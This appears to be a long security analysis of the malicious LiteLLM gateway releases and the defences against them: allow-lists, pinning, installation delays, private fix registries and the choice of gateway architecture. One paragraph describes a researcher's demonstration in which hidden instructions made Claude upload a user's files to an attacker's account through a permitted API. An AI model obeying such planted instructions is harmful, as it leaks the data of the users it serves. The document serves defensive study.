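An allow-list also helps detect infections, because blocked connections can be logged. The March back door contacted its server every five minutes, so an infected gateway would have recorded up to 288 blocked attempts a day. The October one would have produced about 24 a day just by trying to read its list. A gateway has almost no reason to contact an unlisted destination, so even one attempt deserves investigation. Companies that kept their outbound logs can search them for both March domains, which Safety lists as signs of infection. GMO Flatt Security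 recommends checking the same kind of logs for the October attack.

### Evidence from victims and investigators

The evidence for using an allow-list against these attacks comes from analysis of the malware. Snyk and OSV describe the malware's destinations in detail, but neither names an organisation that an outbound rule protected. According to ITmedia, GMO Flatt Security says the October attack harmed no users of its Takumi Guard service, but it credits a delay on installing new packages.

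The lack of a named case is weak evidence against the rules, because a company whose firewall stopped the theft has little reason to announce that it installed malware and may not have noticed. The 153-gigabyte archive from the March campaign, which Help Net Security describes, contains only data that got out. It confirms that many machines had no effective restriction, but not how many others did. The same is true of the AWS credentials that the October attacker tested within hours.

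The tj-actions attack of 2025 offers some indirect support for restricting outbound connections. A tool that monitors build machines' outgoing connections revealed the attack because the altered component downloaded a script from an address that the builds did not normally contact. However, the tool did not prevent the theft for most of the affected projects.

### Data sent through permitted destinations

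An allow-list restricts where data can go but usually not whose account receives it. If a gateway is allowed to contact a model provider, malware inside it may be able to send stolen data to an attacker's account at the same provider. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this weakness in Claude's code execution environment. The allow-list included Anthropic's API, so hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

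Microsoft gives each customer of its Azure OpenAI service a separate name under one shared domain, so a wildcard rule for the whole domain also permits connections to an account that an attacker has opened there. Listing each name is much safer, though an operator with accounts in several regions may find a wildcard more convenient. Some services offer better controls. For example, a customer with a private connection to Amazon's storage service can limit that connection to storage in its own accounts.

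Both LiteLLM attacks sent stolen data to domains the attackers had set up for the purpose, which an exact allow-list can block. Neither is known to have sent data through a permitted provider. An attacker who expected an allow-list would probably try the permitted services first, so the policy gives less protection against a theft designed for gateways than against these two.

### Laptops and build machines

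Restricting the gateway's outbound connections doesn't protect other machines that install the same package. GitHub's hosted build machines can connect anywhere by default, and so can most laptops. In March the malware reached both, and the August archive came largely from build machines.

Build machines are harder to restrict because they do more varied work. BoostSecurity Labs found that one of LiteLLM's test jobs had access to more than 230 secrets, including keys for every model provider the project integrates with. To test those integrations, the job has to connect to dozens of outside companies.

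One solution is to divide the build into steps with different network access. A step that installs packages can be limited to the company's copy of the package registry, and a step that tests code without outside services can run with no network access. The installation step needs its own allow-list because, as Snyk warns, the March malware could run during installation.

The operator also has to prevent an intruder from changing these rules. Jensen and Wang found that the October attacker stole secrets through new automated jobs. If an allow-list had been only a setting in the job files, the attacker could have left it out. A firewall that the repository's owner cannot change would have been stronger, though the attacker might still have written the secrets to build logs on GitHub and read them through the stolen accounts.

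### Gateways with many destinations

The example policy is short because its gateway does little. LiteLLM supports more than 100 models, and it can also connect agents to tool servers and send records to many monitoring services. Operators may add webhooks, which are addresses that the gateway notifies of events such as a team exceeding its budget. The list grows with the number of these features a company uses, so a company that only calls two providers can still have a short one.

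Tool servers are the hardest destinations to restrict because teams often want to add new ones. If every addition needs a security review, people will press for a wildcard or for permission to connect anywhere. A company can avoid this by running tool connections and webhooks in a separate service that has its own list of allowed destinations and no provider keys. The team that manages tools can then add destinations without opening new routes from the gateway that holds the keys. This works only if the service cannot relay whatever the gateway sends it, so it should accept requests only for approved tools and in a fixed format.

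## Controlling which gateway code gets installed

Limits on privileges and outbound connections reduce the harm a malicious release can do once it is running, but an organisation can also avoid installing it. Both LiteLLM attacks depended on people fetching a version within hours of publication, and a few fairly simple controls prevent that.

### Four controls on the user's side

Pinning a version means telling the installer to fetch one exact release, such as LiteLLM 1.82.6. The installer then ignores newer releases until someone changes the pinned version number.

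Pinning a fingerprint ties the installation to an exact file. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different code. The installer calculates the fingerprint of each download and stops if it differs from the saved one. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) advises readers to copy the fingerprint from the package's page on PyPI. This works well for a release that has been public for weeks, but it doesn't protect against a new malicious release, because the page would list the malicious file's own fingerprint.

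An installation delay makes the installer skip any file younger than a set age. The widely used Python installers pip and uv offer this setting, and PyPI's incident report on the March attack gives a delay of three days as an example.

An internal mirror is a company's own package store, from which its machines install software. It keeps out malicious releases only if it is restricted to approved versions. Many mirrors copy from PyPI whatever a machine requests. Such a mirror could have fetched version 1.82.8 in March and kept serving it after PyPI withdrew it.

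A version pin protects only the projects that contain it. An editor plugin installed LiteLLM on Callum McMahon's laptop, so pins in his projects would not have helped. A machine-wide delay on installing new releases would have helped, provided the plugin's installer read that setting.

Pinning LiteLLM alone also leaves its dependencies free to change, so an installation could still pull in a malicious release of one of them. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM users were not affected because the gateway calls Mistral's API directly and does not install that package. A lock file keeps dependencies from changing by recording the version and fingerprint of every package in an installation, including the indirect ones. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a command many developers use for this purpose, records only versions.

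Automatic update tools can undo the benefit of pinning a version. GitHub's Dependabot proposes an update when a new version is released, and a project's tests may then install and run that version before anyone has looked at it. SecurityWeek reports that Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing ordinary updates. GitHub chose three days to outlast most attacks of this kind without delaying updates longer than necessary.

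### Why "latest" is not a pin

A container tag is a label that the publisher can move from one image to another. LiteLLM decides when to move its "latest" tag, which does not always point to its most recently published image. According to the release notes for LiteLLM *v1.97.1*, that maintenance release does not move "latest" because a newer stable line already exists.

Operators may not notice when the tag moves. By default, Kubernetes checks for a new image each time it starts a container tagged "latest". A gateway that restarted during the October attack could therefore have started running the malware without anyone deciding to upgrade. The "lts" tag for LiteLLM's long-term-support versions has the same weakness because, according to Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes*, it always points to the newest release on that line.

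A tag with a full version number is safer, but only if the registry stops anyone from reusing it for a different image. An operator can avoid relying on the registry for this by requesting an image by its digest, a hash of its contents. The container software then rejects any image that doesn't match.

Pinning a version number on PyPI had a related weakness. PyPI does not let anyone replace a file, but until July 2026 a project could add new files to an old release. A release often includes separate files for different operating systems and Python versions, and the installer picks the one that best suits the machine. An attacker with a publishing token could have added a malicious file to a version that people had pinned months earlier, and some of their installers would have picked it. Checking the download against a saved fingerprint would have blocked the malicious file.

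PyPI closed most of this gap by rejecting new files more than 14 days after a release (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Developers had discussed a limit in January 2024, but the idea stalled because some projects used late uploads to support new versions of Python. After the attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx revived the idea, PyPI checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. In *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant argued that the registry should act because many users do not save fingerprints.

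PyPI knows of no attack that added files to an older release. Its rule against doing so would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack, since both used new version numbers, but the March attackers held a token that would have let them add files to older versions. PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet because they have no official way to check whether a release is closed to new files, so saving the fingerprint is still safer for now.

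### The controls applied to the two attacks

In both attacks, the malicious files were gone from every registry within about two and a half hours. A three-day delay is nearly 30 times as long.

| Control | March: 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | October: 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pin to an earlier version | Avoids the malware | Avoids the malware |
| Fingerprint saved before the attack | Avoids the malware | Avoids the malware |
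| Three-day installation delay | Avoids the malware | Avoids the PyPI package; images need their own delay |
| Mirror that serves only approved versions | Avoids the malware unless someone approves it within hours | Avoids the malware unless someone approves it within hours |
| Official image tagged "latest" (not a pin) | Unaffected, because the image did not use the malicious package | Delivers the malware to anyone who pulls it during the attack |
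| Comparison with the public source | Reveals altered or added files | Reveals three added files |

The delay settings in pip and uv do not apply to container images. An operator who uses images has to wait before changing the pinned digest, or set a delay in the tool that updates it.

A mirror helps only if machines cannot install packages from anywhere else, which an outbound firewall rule can enforce. When pip searches both a mirror and PyPI, it normally takes the highest version it finds in either, which for a time in March was 1.82.8.

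### Comparing the package with its source

Before installing a release, a company can also download and unpack the package and compare it with the source code published for the same version. This comparison would have exposed the malware in both attacks, because the public source was clean each time.

After the March attack, LiteLLM audited its earlier releases by comparing them with their source. All 20 packages and 20 container images it lists matched. This suggests the comparison would raise few false alarms, so a company could have its mirror run it automatically and hold back any package that differs from its source.

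Comparing a package with its public source cannot find malware that is in both. The comparison is also harder when the package contains compiled code, which has already been translated into machine instructions. In June, LiteLLM announced that it was moving the gateway to Rust, a compiled language. To check the compiled parts, someone has to recompile the source and get an identical file, which requires a carefully controlled build. An unexpected startup file would still stand out, but malware inside a compiled component might not.

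Container images are even harder to check because they contain an operating system and many other packages. LiteLLM 1.97.1 only fixed the image's build and updated its dependencies, so a check of LiteLLM's own code would have missed every change.

### Waiting while a known flaw is open

A delay that keeps out malicious releases can also hold back security fixes. LiteLLM released the fix for CVE-2026-42208, the database flaw in its key check, before the advisory came out, and the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaw came more than five days after the advisory.

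A three-day delay would therefore have ended at least two days before that attempt, but a seven-day delay might not have ended in time. Companies that relied on GitHub's automatic alerts heard of the flaw later, but by then the fixed version was more than three days old, so a three-day delay would no longer have blocked it. LiteLLM's blog post about the flaw is dated 29 April, three days after the attempt. For many operators, learning about the flaw late was a bigger problem than a short installation delay would have been.

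According to Help Net Security, the flaw in LiteLLM's MCP test function that CISA listed as exploited in June had been public since April. Version 1.83.7 also fixed this flaw, so anyone still exposed in June had put off upgrading for weeks, and a three-day delay matters little by comparison.

These cases may be a poor guide to the future. Jensen and colleagues argue that anyone can now ask an AI model to compare a new release with the previous one and identify the flaw that the new release fixes. LiteLLM therefore assumes that attacks begin after a release, not after an advisory. If so, attackers start work when the delay begins, and every day of waiting adds risk. The company gives no example of an attack that began this way, but its assumption is reasonable for a public project that attackers already watch.

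The usual solution is to exempt security fixes from the delay. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, do this by default, and pip and uv let a user override the delay for a single installation. The exemption should name the version that contains the fix, because the newest release may be malicious, as LiteLLM's was soon after its March logging fix. Comparing the package with its source before an urgent upgrade restores some of the protection lost by skipping the delay.

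### Who would notice the malware

If everyone waited, nobody might be left to discover a malicious release. The March attack partly supports this objection, since McMahon found the malware only because he had installed it. Willison (2026) describes how McMahon used Claude to confirm that a fresh download from PyPI contained the malicious code. Claude also suggested PyPI's security address. PyPI received 13 reports from users about the attack.

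The October attack is evidence against this, because several security companies spotted the malicious release within six minutes. Such companies scan new packages as they appear and don't rely on reports from victims, so they aren't slowed down when users delay installation.

It is less clear whether scanners alone would have caught the March malware. OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* includes an automated finding from the OpenSSF Package Analysis project, which flagged version 1.82.8 for running suspicious commands. The finding has no timestamp, so it may have come after McMahon's warning.

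Some people will always install new releases early, because many installations fetch the newest version automatically and developers who need a new feature will not wait. A company can also deliberately test each release early, using an isolated machine that installs it immediately, holds only fake credentials and records every outgoing connection.

A short delay works less well against malware that is hard to notice. Mozilla.ai notes that the March code could have gone unnoticed for days or weeks without the bug that crashed McMahon's laptop. In 2024, a back door in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on most Linux systems, was public for about five weeks before Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating slow logins on a test system. A three-day delay would not have kept it out, but most stable Linux distributions never shipped it because they adopt new versions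 slowly.

An attacker who knew that users waited three days could also write malware that did nothing for four days. Scanners that read the code might still find it, but a short test run would not. A delay of a few days works best against thieves who try to collect as many credentials as possible before someone notices, as in both LiteLLM attacks.

### Fixes that some users get first

LiteLLM runs a private registry that is meant to get security fixes to users before attackers can study them. LiteLLM chooses which organisations can use it, unlike an internal mirror, which a company runs for itself. For the most severe flaws, LiteLLM will release the fix in the registry first and publish it with the advisory later. LiteLLM announced the plan on 27 October 2026 and opened the permanent registry on 12 November.

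Jensen and colleagues describe a three-week trial of releasing a security fix privately before publishing it. On 6 October, LiteLLM finished a fix for a flaw that let anyone who could reach a gateway over the network become its administrator. Only gateways with an enterprise licence had the flaw, so the company could give those customers the fix privately without leaving its free users exposed. It published the fix and the advisory on 27 October.

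The case for this practice is strongest if attackers can work out a flaw from its fix. An attacker may then need only hours, while a large company may need days to test and deploy an upgrade. Jensen and colleagues consider the trial a success, although LiteLLM kept the fix secret for a week longer than planned because it struggled to make sure that every customer had applied it. Customers of the private registry also escaped the malicious release of 21 October, according to Help Net Security.

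But the flaw in the trial was unusually convenient. If the next one affects every gateway, free users could unknowingly run vulnerable software for weeks while every customer has the fix. Anyone who obtained a copy of the fix could compare it with the public version to find the flaw. LiteLLM says it is considering how to include open-source users.

Secrecy also depends on LiteLLM's own security. The October attacker was inside the company's systems for 11 days of the trial and could probably have read the secret fix, though there is no report that they did.

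The secrecy also complicated the response to the malicious release. LiteLLM told affected users to rebuild from version 1.106.2, but the public 1.106 line did not get the fix for the critical flaw until 1.106.5, six days later. An enterprise customer who missed the private notice and followed this advice would presumably have removed the malware but kept the flaw, with no public advisory to warn them.

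Private releases weaken the other controls too. They deliberately differ from the public source, so comparing the two would flag even a legitimate release. Security companies that scan public registries may never see them, and customers have good reason to install them immediately. If an attacker got malware into the private registry, it could remain there much longer than 1.107.0 did on PyPI.

Running two registries was also a lot of work for LiteLLM, which had to build, test and publish every release twice. Its release engineers spent most of the three weeks on fixes for older versions. The trial may have contributed to the company's decision to relax its approval rule that month, although nobody has shown that it did.

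Linux distributions have long shared details of severe flaws before publication, through a private mailing list that limits secrecy to 14 days. Its members use the time to prepare updates for all their users, including those who pay nothing. LiteLLM's practice is easy to defend when a flaw affects only the customers who receive the fix. When a flaw affects every gateway, the practice would need a similarly short, fixed limit and some way to protect free users.

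## One shared gateway or direct connections to each provider

A company can also avoid the risks of a gateway by letting each application call the providers directly. Its other options are to harden a shared gateway or pay a specialist to run one. Searches for alternatives to LiteLLM rose after the March attack, according to Vercel, a hosting company that sells a managed gateway. Many of the others giving advice on this choice also sell one of the options.

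### Keep one gateway and harden it

The main argument for a shared gateway is that one team can protect one server better than twelve teams can protect twelve applications. Companies already accept this reasoning for staff logins, which they keep in a single, closely guarded identity system. In ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, Li Zhao of Black Duck, which sells software security services, recommends giving gateways the same scrutiny.

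LiteLLM, which sells enterprise and cloud versions of its gateway, favours a shared gateway. It says this lets several business units use the same agents while each request, its permissions and its cost stay tied to the person who made it. The consultant Médéric Hurier, in *LiteLLM is the known option. agentgateway is the open one*, also wants one place for identity, policy and audit records, but favours a rival open-source product.

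A shared gateway also helps when providers fail. Tech Trenches, a practitioner's newsletter, still recommended one after the October attack, provided the operator treats it "as a vault". It cites Brightwave, a company whose agents process billions of tokens a day. Brightwave's own router can reach the same Claude model through Anthropic, Amazon or Google, so an outage at one need not interrupt its product. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for all customers after a US government directive. A company with a gateway could have moved every application to another model with one change, but only if it had already tested the replacement.

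FutureSearch, whose researcher discovered the March malware, kept using LiteLLM afterwards. It became cautious about upgrades and usually stayed a release or two behind. As a result, it later deployed a version with a bug that left its billing system without cost data, three weeks after LiteLLM had fixed the bug.

### Pay a specialist to run it

Customers of a managed gateway don't install the gateway software, so they can't install a malicious release of it. Gibbs (2026), the chief executive of Inworld AI, says his company's managed gateway has "no self-hosted attack surface". Respan, another seller, says it stores the provider keys itself, which keeps them out of customers' settings and off their build machines.

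A managed service can also fix every customer's gateway at once. LiteLLM fixed the Host-header bypass on its own cloud service before disclosing it. Companies that ran the gateway themselves had to learn of the flaw and then upgrade.

Vercel says that whether a company should run its own gateway depends mainly on who will keep it patched. A production LiteLLM server usually comes with a Postgres database and Redis, so the company has three systems to maintain. Vercel advises companies with enough staff for this work to run their own gateway, which keeps prompts and keys on their own network. This advice is more credible because it goes against Vercel's commercial interest.

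Attackers can also reach the specialist through its own suppliers. On 19 April 2026 Vercel disclosed a break-in that began at Context.ai, which makes an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. Trend Micro reports that the attackers stole login tokens from Context.ai, used them to enter Vercel's internal systems and exposed environment variables from a limited number of customers' projects. *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed* (Paganini, 2026) describes these variables as non-sensitive. The projects were on Vercel's hosting platform, so the case is little evidence about the security of its gateway, but Vercel's customers had no control over which AI tools its employees used.

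A managed gateway may hold the keys of thousands of companies, which makes it a more valuable target than any one customer's server. Customers also must trust the operator not to copy or change their traffic, and they depend on its reliability and business plans. Vercel lists three outages at its competitor OpenRouter between August 2025 and February 2026. Vercel also says that Helicone, another gateway company, stopped adding features after Mintlify bought it in March.

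Some companies run their own gateway and have it forward requests to a managed one. This keeps the provider keys off the company's server, but both gateways can read every prompt, and the company still has to patch its own.

### Do without a gateway

The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that Jim Fan, an AI director at Nvidia, responded to the March attack by recommending lean, custom-built code over long chains of dependencies. *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* reports that Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, suggested having a language model "yoink" simple functions into a developer's own code. Neither man was promoting a gateway. Even *Top 5 LLM Gateway Alternatives After the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, which ranks a gateway called Bifrost first, includes direct connections and says some teams don't need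 a gateway.

The case for direct connections is strongest for an application that uses one provider. The code that sends a request and reads the answer can be short enough for a developer to review completely. If each application has its own provider key, an attacker who breaks into one application gets only that key, and no server holds them all.

The code for direct connections grows as the application needs more features. The PyPI page for *litelm* describes a small library that imitates LiteLLM's format and has only two direct dependencies, one of which is OpenAI's own package. It has no gateway server, routing, response caching or cost tracking. A company that needs these features has to write and maintain them itself, and outside researchers are unlikely to look for flaws in code they can't see.

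LiteLLM also offers litellm-core, a smaller package for applications that don't need the gateway. It has fewer required dependencies, according to LiteLLM's *Getting Started*, but its users still depend on how well LiteLLM's developers protect their releases.

### Comparing the expected losses

Suppose a company has twelve applications that call providers directly. Each has a 2% chance of compromise in a year, and each compromise causes one unit of loss. The expected loss is 12 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.24 units a year. If all twelve instead share one gateway with the same 2% chance of compromise, and a compromise would expose all of them, the expected loss is also 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 units a year.

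The averages are equal, but the losses arrive differently:

| Arrangement | Chance of any loss in a year | Chance of losing all twelve units | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connections, independent risks | 21.5% | Almost zero | 0.24 |
| Direct connections, half the risk from a shared package | About 12% | 1% | About 0.24 |
| One gateway | 2% | 2% | 0.24 |

With direct connections, the company should expect a small loss about one year in five. With a gateway, it would usually go decades without a loss and then suffer one twelve times as large. A company that could not survive the large loss should prefer direct connections, even though the average loss is the same.

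For a company that cares only about the average, the choice depends on whether the gateway is more likely to be breached than the average application. There are no good figures for either. Two supply-chain attacks and several exploited flaws in one year suggest that 2% is too low for a LiteLLM server that faces the internet and installs every new version immediately. Running the same software on a private network and waiting three days before installing new packages and images would have avoided all three malicious releases and kept strangers from reaching the flaws. How a company runs its gateway may therefore matter more than which product it chooses.

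This calculation slightly understates the expected loss with a gateway, because attackers can still break into the applications behind it. They would get virtual keys instead of provider keys, along with whatever data the application holds. If each of these break-ins causes a loss of 0.1 units, they add 0.024 units a year. The gateway then has the lower expected loss only if its own chance of compromise is below 1.8%.

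The calculation also makes direct connections look safer than they are, because one attack can hit several applications at once. The middle row of the table assumes that half of each application's risk comes from a package that all twelve install. The average barely changes, but the company now has a 1% chance of losing everything, which direct connections were supposed to prevent.

A shared gateway makes it easier to respond to such an attack. If twelve applications each have their own keys for three providers, the company may have to find and replace 36 keys. With a gateway it replaces three, and the applications can keep their virtual keys unless the attacker copied those too. This could save hours, which matters because the October attacker was testing stolen credentials within four and a half hours. But someone still has to revoke the keys, and LiteLLM left its exposed master key working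 for months.

### The malicious Mistral package

Direct connections often rely on packages that the providers publish, and attackers can compromise those as well. On 12 May 2026 someone uploaded a malicious version of mistralai, Mistral's Python package for calling its models. In its advisory, Mistral (2026) says the release, version 2.4.6, was available for roughly three hours. On Linux, loading this version started a background process that collected credentials.

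OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026) attributes the release to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM. The release was part of a worm campaign that hit more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Mistral traced its compromise to TanStack, a software project whose packages the worm had infected, and found that an affected developer's device was involved.

A company that called Mistral directly could have installed the malware with Mistral's official package. LiteLLM's gateway calls Mistral over HTTP without that package, so for those three hours reaching Mistral through LiteLLM was safer than using the package.

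The case is a stronger argument against provider packages than against direct connections. A developer who wrote the HTTP request by hand, as Fan and Karpathy would presumably prefer, was just as safe as LiteLLM's users. Waiting three days before installing new releases would also have kept the malicious version out. But a team that replaces a gateway with three providers' packages has to trust three release pipelines, and it may use each package in many of its applications.

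Mistral's precautions were not obviously worse than LiteLLM's. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that Mistral's normal pipeline used trusted publishing, the method LiteLLM adopted after March, and that the malicious upload bypassed it. Mistral's repository had no matching commit or release run. Trusted publishing protects a project only if attackers have no other way to upload, so *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, overstates its value in claiming that it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". Mozilla.ai promotes its own library, any-llm, as a replacement for LiteLLM.

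### The safety checks that a gateway provides

Removing a gateway also removes the guardrails that run on it. If the company in the example uses its gateway to keep customers' bank details out of prompts, each of the twelve teams would have to add and maintain that check in its own application. The providers have their own safeguards, but these don't account for which data a particular company forbids its staff to send.

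*LiteLLM compromise pushes gateway adoption*, from the investment research site Sacra, says companies buy Kong's gateway partly because it is difficult to rely on every application team. If each of twelve teams independently had a 90% chance of getting a check right, there would be only a 28% chance that all twelve did. On average, 1.2 applications would run without a working check.

Suppose the shared checks prevent harm worth 0.01 units per application each year, an invented figure. Without any of them, the company would lose an extra 0.12 units, half as much as its expected loss from break-ins. Including this loss raises the break-even point from 1.8% to 2.8%, so a gateway could still be the better choice even if it were more likely to be breached than the average application. For a company whose gateway only routes requests, the figure for prevented harm would be zero.

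The gateway's checks also protect a company only if they can stop a request. According to LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* release notes, operators can set a guardrail to log an error and let the request continue, an option meant for non-critical checks. A company that uses this setting everywhere would lose less protection by removing the gateway.

Moving the checks into the applications may also bring in more outside code. LiteLLM lists Guardrails AI, which makes a package for checking models' outputs, among the victims of the May campaign. If a company installed such a package in twelve applications, it would add another dependency that could compromise all twelve.

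A separate inspection service would let the company keep one set of checks without a gateway. Each application would send its text there first and then call the provider with its own key. However, that key also lets the application skip the inspection, which could happen because of a bug, developers rushing to meet a deadline, or an intruder. With a gateway, an application that has only a virtual key must go through the gateway to reach a model.
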